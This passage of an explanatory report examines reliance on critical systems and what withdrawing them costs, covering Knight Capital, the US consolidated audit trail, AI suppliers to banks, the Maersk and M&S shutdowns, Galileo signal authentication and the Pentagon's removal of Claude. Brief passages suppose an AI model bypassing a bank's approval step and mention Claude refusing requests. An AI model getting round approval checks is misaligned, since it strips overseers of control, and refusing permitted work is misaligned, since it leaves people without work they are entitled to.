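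Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but had not connected it to the router. The positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the router almost at once. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading, but even a $100 million limit would have taken effect within a minute. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million.

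Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule was introduced and decided that it complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Before the market opened on the day of the failure, its computers sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them.

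The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first case under the rule. Brokers had been able to install checks within a year, but the regulator had not had enough time to find out whether those checks covered the right programs. A bank that adds an approval step to an AI system could make the same mistake if it tests the step but not what happens when the model bypasses it.

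Knight told customers to send their orders elsewhere that day, and the market kept operating. The public needed brokers but did not depend on Knight in particular, since competitors offered the same service through similar connections.

### The consolidated audit trail

Regulators took nearly five months to publish their account of the flash crash. Each market kept its own records in its own format, so investigators had to piece them together. On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders, the consolidated audit trail. If a customer tells a broker to sell 1,000 shares, and the broker passes the order to a second firm that splits it among three exchanges, the audit trail links every step so that an investigator can follow the order.

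The SEC adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in 2012. The agency told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to design the system together, and approved their plan in 2016. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would still not record the E-mini sales that began the flash crash.

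The audit trail also costs far more than expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Much of the overrun came from growth in trading. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. Each record therefore cost less than half what the SEC had expected. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, the exchanges cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

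Privacy caused a separate dispute. The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses and social security numbers in the database, which the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC removed these requirements gradually and made the change permanent in January 2026. Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades, but have to ask brokers for the name.

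#### The legal dispute over who pays

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 arrangement for sharing the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the audit trail in place. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main problem was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the audit trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

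The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that arrangement too. In its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, supported their challenge and their request to suspend the order. In another lawsuit, investors dispute the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the audit trail itself with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data directly to the SEC. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), 29 exchanges and associations would give up their role in governing the system, and the public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. SIFMA, Citadel, FINRA and several exchanges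 had already supported public funding. Rule 613 stays in force unless the SEC adopts the proposal, which would make the audit trail depend on continued funding from Congress.

The audit trail arrived 12 years after its adoption, but regulators now depend on it, and shutting it down would be difficult. FINRA retired its own older system in September 2021, and the SEC acknowledges that regulators have no other source that shows individual orders across all the markets.

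### Why checks at the gateway came first

| Safeguard | Adopted | In operation | Who had to build it | Who benefits most directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on each order | November 2010 | By November 2011 | Each broker separately | The broker, whose own money is at risk |
| Price bands | 2012 | In stages from April 2013 | The exchanges together, using one formula | Everyone trading the stock |
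| Audit trail | 2012 | Completed July 2024 | The exchanges together, then every broker | Regulators and investors |

A broker could add checks to its own systems without its competitors' agreement. Orders still reached the exchanges in the same format, so the checks were compatible with existing systems, like the signed records that protect internet routes. The broker also had a financial reason to install them, since they could help prevent a loss like Knight's.

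Building the audit trail required competing exchanges to agree on a format, a contractor and how to split the bill, and none of them would earn more by finishing early. Each year of delay also meant more trading to record, more parties with a stake in the design and more time for lawsuits. Price bands required cooperation too, but the exchanges only had to agree on a few rules and share prices they already published. They also all lost business when investors stopped trusting the market.

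The audit trail was also a far larger project, and avoidable choices by the SEC caused some of its delay. The SEC told the exchanges to govern the system jointly and approved their plan before settling who would pay. Its latest proposal is an attempt to undo both decisions.

### How much banks and insurers rely on AI

Similarly, a bank can put a spending limit on its own AI trading model, but it cannot by itself fix a weakness in a model it rents from the same supplier as its competitors.

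Financial firms use AI widely, but mostly for work they consider minor. In a survey of 118 firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 75% of all firms and 95% of insurers used AI. The firms rated 62% of their uses as having low importance to the business and 16% as having high importance. About 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions entirely without people. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee still put adoption at about three-quarters. The share of important uses has probably risen since the survey as models have improved.

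Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses in the survey, up from 17% two years earlier. The three suppliers named most often in each category made up 73% of mentions for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data. These percentages don't measure how much essential work each supplier did, so a bank that rents a model to summarise meetings counts the same as one that uses it to detect fraud.

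The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked good data on suppliers. This data is hard to collect partly because a bank may not know whose model it is using. It might buy fraud detection from one company and customer service from another without learning that both run on the same language model, in the same cloud company's data centres.

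### How one supplier's failure would spread

The simplest case is an outage, such as the one on 20 October 2025, when a fault at an Amazon cloud site in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including those of the British banks Lloyds and Halifax. Amazon restored most services within a day. The fault was unrelated to AI, but an AI model hosted at a single site would fail in the same way. Banks that used the model to screen payments would then have to hold payments, let them through unchecked or find people to check them.

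A faulty model that keeps running may do more harm than one that stops, because nobody notices the fault at first. If an update makes a widely used model miss one kind of fraud, criminals can commit that fraud at every bank that uses it. If many investment funds ask the same model to interpret bad news, they may all sell the same assets at once, much as automated sellers did in 2010. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about such correlated behaviour in April 2025, as a risk rather than something that had already happened.

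Permanent withdrawal is harder still, because every customer has to move at the same time. In a hypothetical example, supplier A does 60 units of the banks' AI work each day and supplier B does 40. Supplier B is using 80% of its computers, so it could do at most 50 units. One small bank could easily move from A to B. But if A withdraws, B has room for only 10 of A's 60 units and can't take the other 50 until it expands. This shortage could occur even if each bank had successfully tested its own move to B.

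### What the EU and UK rules require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, covers almost every kind of financial firm. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house without disrupting its business. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Before signing a contract, it must also consider how easily it could replace the supplier. The same duties apply to a rented AI model as to a payment system if the function is important enough.

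European regulators can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and supervise it directly. They can inspect it, make recommendations and fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day that it refuses to cooperate, for up to six months. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. A bank that buys a model from its developer may therefore have a supplier that regulators don't supervise directly, even if one of the three supervised cloud companies offers the same model.

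Britain's regime for critical third parties puts more of the work on the supplier. A company designated by the Treasury must map the people and systems behind its services, test every year whether it could keep those services running through a severe disruption, and rehearse its response to an incident. It must also plan how to end its services in an orderly way and return customers' data. As a last resort, regulators can forbid it to serve financial firms.

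The British rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bind no supplier until the Treasury designates it. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any, and urged it to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers. Until it does, British regulators have to rely mainly on banks' own duties, which include planning for a supplier's sudden failure.

### Whether anyone has used an exit plan

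There seems to be no public case of a large bank using one of these plans to move a critical AI service to another supplier. Banks do change suppliers, and many can already send a request to a second language model. But a test of a plan can consist of managers reading through it in a meeting. The EU law does not require a live switch, and regulators do not normally publish the results. Rehearsals can also miss a lot, as TSB's failed move to a new platform in 2018 showed.

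Amsterdam Trade Bank, a small Dutch bank with Russian owners, went bankrupt in April 2022 after American and British sanctions led technology companies and other suppliers to abruptly stop serving it. Its administrators had to go to court to get access to e-mails that Microsoft held. The sanctions also cut the bank off from other banks, so better technology planning alone might not have saved it. Still, a bank that plans only for technical faults would not be ready to lose its suppliers for legal reasons, as this one did.

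Exit plans also determine how quickly a regulator can act. Under the EU law, if a critical supplier does not fix a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend its service or end their contracts. They must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. If a bank's plan would take two years, the authorities must choose between waiting two years and ordering a suspension the bank cannot safely carry out.

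## Logistics: what happens when planning systems are switched off

Banks have rarely had to use their exit plans, so there is little evidence of how well the plans would work. Logistics provides better evidence. Cyberattacks forced a shipping company in 2017 and a retailer in 2025 to work for weeks without many of their systems, and their losses give a rough idea of what a deliberate shutdown might cost.

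### What planning software does

A supply chain moves goods from factories through ports and warehouses to shops. In large firms, software makes most of the routine calculations along the way:

| Task | What the software calculates | What staff can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | How much of each product each shop will sell | Assume last week's sales, adjusted for holidays and weather |
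| Stock ordering | How much to order, and when | Count the shelves and telephone orders for the best-selling products |
| Routing | Which lorry visits which shops, and in what order | Repeat fixed routes, often with half-empty lorries |
| Warehouse scheduling | Where to put each pallet and when to fetch it | Search by eye and handle fewer products |
| Port scheduling | Where to stack each container and when to load it | Track containers on paper |

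Forecasts affect how much stock a firm needs. Suppose a pharmacy sells 100 packets of a medicine a day, and its stock has to last four days. It needs 400 packets for expected sales, plus a safety stock in case the forecast is too low. A standard formula for the safety stock is

1.65 × typical daily error × √(number of days).

The factor of 1.65 gives the shop about a 95% chance of not running out, if errors on different days are unrelated. With a typical error of 20 packets a day, the safety stock is 1.65 × 20 × 2 = 66 packets. If the typical error doubles, the shop needs 132.

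Better forecasts therefore let a firm hold less stock, which saves money and reduces waste. But if the forecasts stop, a firm with less stock has less time to arrange another way of ordering before it runs out. A shop with 20 days of stock has nearly three weeks to organise ordering by hand, while a shop that sells fresh sandwiches may have one day. Tight schedules have a similar effect, because if a warehouse gives each lorry a half-hour slot, one late lorry delays those behind it.

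### How much of this is AI

Surveys suggest AI is less common in logistics than in finance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses used AI in early May 2026, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. Wholesalers are also below the national average, although the larger ones are adopting AI faster, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Because large firms use AI more, the share of firms using it understates how common it is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

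None of these figures measures AI in supply-chain planning. A retailer that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as an AI user, while one that forecasts sales with older statistical software may not. *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* (The Brussels Times, 2025) reports that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, most commonly to analyse written language.

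The shutdowns below are therefore evidence about dependence on planning software in general. They are still relevant to AI because staff who lose a forecast have to order stock without it, however the forecast was made.

### Maersk in 2017

In late June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to about 7,000 companies. One was Maersk, a Danish group that controlled 15% of the world's container-shipping capacity. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that Maersk temporarily lost access to all its applications and data. Its ships kept sailing, but the affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days, and its Los Angeles terminal closed from 27 June to 1 July.

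The attack affected 17 terminals, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. Some had to find extra space for export containers because staff could not look up the bookings. Maersk's shipping line was also briefly unable to accept new electronic bookings.

Maersk's staff kept goods moving with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes while the company reinstalled more than 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. According to Supply Chain Dive, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that this would normally take at least six months and that volume fell by 20% in the meantime. Wired reported in 2018 that the records controlling access to Maersk's network survived only on a server in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect before the attack.

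Maersk's chief executive said that business was back to normal after two weeks, but the financial effects lasted longer. Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017) attributes a 2.5% fall in shipping volumes and a 3.9% rise in unit costs that quarter to the company's recovery measures. The volume figure is consistent with Snabe's, since a 20% fall lasting 11 days would reduce a 92-day quarter's volume by about 2.4%. In a statement in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, Maersk put the total cost at $250 million to $300 million. That was about three days' revenue for its transport and logistics business.

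Maersk carried about four-fifths of its usual cargo with almost no working computers. It probably could not have kept this up for much longer, because many of the containers on its ships had been booked before the attack.

### Marks and Spencer in 2025

Marks and Spencer (M&S), a British food and clothing retailer, switched off many of its own systems during a cyberattack. The attackers got in by impersonation on 17 April 2025, and the company noticed two days later. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing, M&S executives say that they shut systems down as a defence and that more than half of the company's systems were unaffected at the height of the attack. M&S's case is therefore closer to a deliberate shutdown than Maersk's.

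Marks & Spencer's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports that because the company disconnected its warehouse systems, it had to stop taking orders online and in shops, and could no longer offer collection from shops. The shops stayed open, and staff did the forecasting, ordering and restocking by hand.

Greencore, which makes sandwiches for M&S, went back to pen and paper. Its chief executive told the BBC that it no longer had the usual detailed forecasts, so it was sending M&S more than enough food. Deliveries rose by a fifth, according to the BBC's *M&S supplier resorts to pen and paper after cyber attack* (2025), but some shelves were still empty.

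Part of the difficulty is the number of decisions. M&S has about 1,000 shops, and one industry veteran mentioned 7,000 products to the BBC. If every shop stocked all of them, staff would have to review 7 million combinations of shop and product. At ten seconds each, a single review would take about 19 hours of work per shop. Staff could do this for a few weeks, especially if they concentrated on the best-selling products, but it would be expensive to do permanently.

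The food and clothing businesses suffered in different ways in the half-year to September 2025:

| | Food | Fashion, home and beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Change in sales from a year earlier | Up 7.8% | Down 16.4% |
| Profit margin a year earlier | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| Profit margin after the attack | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Main problem | Waste and price cuts after staff allocated stock by hand | No online sales for more than six weeks, then disrupted stock |

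Food sales rose even though staff were planning by hand, but M&S made about £140 million less profit than it would have made on those sales at the previous year's margin. A new packaging levy and higher employment taxes account for some of the shortfall.

M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the company lost roughly £10 million of profit for each week it could not trade online. Grocery Gazette's *M&S reopens online orders seven weeks after cyber attack* (2025) reported that online orders resumed on 10 June, so the pause cost less than £70 million. M&S estimated its total loss of profit at £300 million before insurance, so most of the loss came from other effects, such as food waste and the slow recovery after online sales resumed.

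Customers could not collect orders from shops again until August. In May 2026, 13 months after the attack, Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) described the effect on clothing availability as still "tapering". The company had received £100 million from insurers by then and recorded another £131.3 million in direct costs, mostly for restoring its systems.

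It is unclear how well M&S had prepared. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Marks and Spencer lacked business continuity plan amid ongoing cyber attack chaos* reports that an unnamed employee told Sky News the company had no continuity plan for such an attack. But the chair of the parliamentary committee said that M&S had held scenario-planning workshops. Norman said that a bank keeps "back-up on back-up" and that a retailer can't afford to. If that is right, a retailer's main fallback is its staff. M&S finished introducing its current food forecasting and ordering system only in the year before the attack, so many staff may have remembered less automated methods. A retailer whose staff had forgotten those methods, or never learned them, would probably do worse.

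### The grounding of American flights in November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) attributes the halt to excessive data traffic on the agency's telecommunications network, which disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. The traffic came from two sites, and the network contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at one of them. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

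Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack. The transportation secretary blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*), but the FAA and L3Harris were still investigating the root cause. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt.

This was a failure of communications, not of AI or supply-chain planning, but it is a useful comparison because aviation has a safe way to stop. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all of them landed safely because controllers still had some radar and radio. Other aircraft could wait on the ground. Food and medicine supplies have no equivalent, because people still need to eat and take medicine while planning is stopped.

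The FAA also imposed a small restriction within three days of the failure, switching off a broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. It could act this quickly because it owned or controlled all the equipment and the network could run without that function.

The FAA blamed its old network rather than its modernisation programme. It has some interest in that explanation because it wants to replace the network. The problem also involved a new router. Installing new equipment in an old system can be risky even when the system badly needs it, as TSB's customers also found.

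### How a restriction would differ from an attack

The losses at Maersk and M&S probably exceed what a planned restriction would cost a similar company. An attack comes without warning and damages many systems at once. M&S staff could not clock in, and some worried about their pay. M&S also had to check that each system was safe from intruders before reconnecting it, which Norman said slowed the return. A regulator restricting only a forecasting system could announce a date in advance, begin with one warehouse, and leave payroll, e-mail and stock records running.

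Notice also gives a company time to build up stock. In the pharmacy example, doubling the forecast error means holding 66 more packets, which is less than a day's sales, and most medicines keep for months. Notice helps much less with sandwiches, because a shop that stocks extra sandwiches has to throw many of them away.

Firms might not have to plan manually under a restriction on AI, because they could still use older forecasting methods. In the M5 forecasting competition of 2020, which used sales data from Walmart, the winning machine-learning entry was about 22% more accurate than the best of the simpler benchmark methods. If the pharmacy had to use the simpler method, its typical error might rise from 20 packets to about 26, and its safety stock from 66 to about 86, an increase equal to a fifth of a day's sales. Today's models may outperform simple methods by more, but a firm that keeps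 a simple forecast running alongside its AI system should be able to comply with a restriction at little extra expense.

In other ways, the attacks make a shutdown look easier than it would be. Maersk and M&S both expected to get their systems back, so staff put up with long hours and suppliers made special efforts to help. A company could not rely on such goodwill after a permanent withdrawal.

M&S's losses are also a poor measure of the harm to the public, which the decision rule for restrictions would need to include. When M&S stopped taking online orders, customers could buy clothes elsewhere, so some of its lost profit probably went to competitors. If a regulator suddenly withdrew a planning system that every supermarket used, customers would have no unaffected supermarket to switch to, and the shortages could be much worse than those at M&S.

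### Adding authentication to satellite navigation

Ships, aircraft and lorries also depend on satellite navigation, and engineers are now adding a safeguard to it without switching anything off. A receiver finds its position by timing signals from at least four satellites, each of which broadcasts the time and details of its orbit. The US military built GPS, the first such system to come into wide civilian use, and encrypted the signals meant for its own forces. The civil signal has a published format and doesn't prove where it came from, so someone with a suitable transmitter can imitate it, which is called spoofing.

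Civilian users came to rely on the signal anyway because it was free, accurate and available almost everywhere. Some alternatives then disappeared, including Loran-C, a ground-based radio navigation system that the United States switched off in 2010. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including civil aircraft, now experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. These errors are especially common around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

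Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began offering a remedy in July 2025, about 12 years after the first designs. Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that navigation data came from Galileo:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short code, or tag, that Galileo has calculated from the data and a secret key.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tag. It cannot check them yet because it does not have the key.
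3. About 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver confirms that the key is genuine by tracing it mathematically to an earlier key that Galileo has digitally signed. It then recalculates the tag. If the two tags match, it accepts the data.

Receivers reject new data tagged with a key that has already been released, so a forger can't wait for the key and then use it. The receiver therefore needs a roughly correct clock that the forger can't alter. It also needs Galileo's public key to check the signature. These signatures use elliptic curves, one of the methods that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace, so the new safeguard will eventually need an upgrade too.

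OSNMA is a compatible retrofit. The tags travel in the signal that most devices already receive, and older receivers ignore them, so nobody has to stop using the existing system, as with the pharmacy's dose field. But a receiver that ignores the tags gets no protection from them. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) explains that manufacturers have to build the checking procedure into their receivers, which must also obtain the public keys. A manufacturer may decide not to update a model it no longer sells, and changes to aircraft equipment usually need a regulator's approval. In September 2025, EUSPA, the agency that runs Galileo's services, still listed civil aviation among the markets where it hoped to encourage adoption (*From Testing to Operations*, 2025).

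The European Union has required OSNMA in one kind of device, the tachograph, which records driving time. Since December 2025, every newly registered lorry and bus has needed a tachograph that can use OSNMA. Rules for new vehicles take effect slowly. If owners replaced a twelfth of the fleet each year, half the vehicles could still lack the safeguard after six years.

Even an updated receiver has only partial protection. OSNMA authenticates the data in a signal but not its arrival time. An attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it late, and a delay of one millionth of a second makes the satellite seem about 300 metres further away. Galileo is preparing a second service to authenticate the timing signal, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Neither service can stop an attacker from jamming the signals with radio noise.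 A ship's crew who learn that their position is false still need radar, landmarks or the stars to find the true one.

Many receivers also combine Galileo with GPS, whose civil signals still lack this protection. An American advisory board has recommended a similar service for GPS, but the RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025) notes that the government would still have to establish it. Galileo also plans to broadcast authentication information for GPS data. Until one of these services is available, a combined receiver must either accept GPS data it cannot check or calculate its position from fewer satellites.

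## Military planning: the removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

In 2026, during a war with Iran, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) removed Anthropic's Claude, an AI model its staff relied on. Unlike Maersk and M&S, the department gave up its system by choice and had no plan to bring it back.

The department removed Claude because Anthropic refused to drop two safety limits, not to make its own use of AI safer. The case is still useful evidence of how fast a large organisation can withdraw an AI model from essential work, and of what happens to a supplier's safety limits when the customer can buy from someone else.

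### Claude's place on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. In February 2026, Claude was still the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*.

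In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and turned large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence, and it had no connection to weapons.

That software included the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from many sources to identify possible targets and speed up decisions about them. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

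The department's leaders seem to have realised only in January 2026 how much they depended on Claude. After American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that the question alarmed Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, who imagined the software failing or refusing a request during the next raid. Michael warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and says the leadership was shocked to be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

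### The two safety limits

The dispute over terms had begun the previous autumn, when the department told Anthropic it wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It believed Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

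The department held that the military, not a company, should decide how to use a tool within the law. Officials told Axios that Anthropic's terms left too many grey areas to be workable. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them when it needed an exception. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful uses. The concern is reasonable, because a commander in battle can't wait for a company's approval.

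The limits existed only in the contract. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. The government's lawyers eventually stopped relying on the danger of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

A model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone interfering. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff used Claude's commercial version rather than the one for national security work. Claude could therefore have refused a request in the middle of a military operation, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it.

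On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If the company refused, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats imply opposite views of how much the department depended on Claude, because a department that could manage without Claude would have little reason to compel Anthropic to supply it. Hegseth told the company that there were "many other vendors to choose from".

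### The order and the court rulings

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour later and made it formal on 3 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told all its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

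The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public. The evidence included an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

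In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other law, sided with the government and refused to suspend the designation before ruling on it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges considered financial harm to one company less serious than interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were sufficient grounds for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

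The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model could shut down and cause an operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said in November that the court probably would.

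The lawsuits probably had little effect on the removal. Lin's injunction left the department free to move to other suppliers, and the department continued to do so. A final victory might let Anthropic compete for military work again, but Lin's rulings do not require the department to resume using Claude.

### What the department had to replace

Some agencies covered by Trump's order used Claude without depending on it and stopped almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Private firms also moved quickly. An investor in defence start-ups said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

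The Defense Department had much more to change. The model was the easiest part to replace. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new one was simple. The department already had some practice, because each new version of Claude completely replaced the old one.

Approval is slower, since a replacement has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, Air Force Times reported. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

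Engineers then had to rebuild the prompts and workflows used with the model. One of Jeans and Stone's sources said Palantir would need to rebuild parts of Maven. Prompts tuned to one model may not suit another, as Cursor found with GPT-5. Developers also expected to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. In the meantime, some staff went back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

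Retraining people may take the longest. Experienced users had learned which prompts Claude handled badly and which of its answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, in the early stages.

Some users also resisted. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that colleagues were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline.

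### Forecasts and results

Before the order, a senior Pentagon official predicted that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass". Hegseth promised a "seamless transition" within six months. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

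Parts of the military moved sooner. A Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

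On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced in early October that it had finished the move. On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

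| Forecast | Result, by the department's account |
|---|---|
| Hegseth: complete within six months | About 90% complete after six and a half months |
| Stanley: over a month just to start moving operations in Iran | Maven moved months before September |
| Saunders: 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | The whole move took a little over seven months |

The BBC's sources contradicted part of this account, saying in late September that Claude was still in Maven. Both versions could be true if Palantir had moved the main platform while some units still used older workflows, but there isn't enough public information to tell. Michael had an interest in reporting success, and the BBC's sources may have seen only part of a large system.

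Two later signs that Claude was hard to remove are weaker than they appear. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from essential systems, but both reports they link to as support are from March. The California court mentions news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April. That suggests the removal was uneven at first, but does not show what remained in use in October.

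Even if Claude stayed in Maven until the end of September, the department missed its own deadline by only about a month and finished much sooner than Saunders's estimate implied. One likely reason is that the estimate was for replacing a whole system, whereas the department kept Maven and changed the model inside it.

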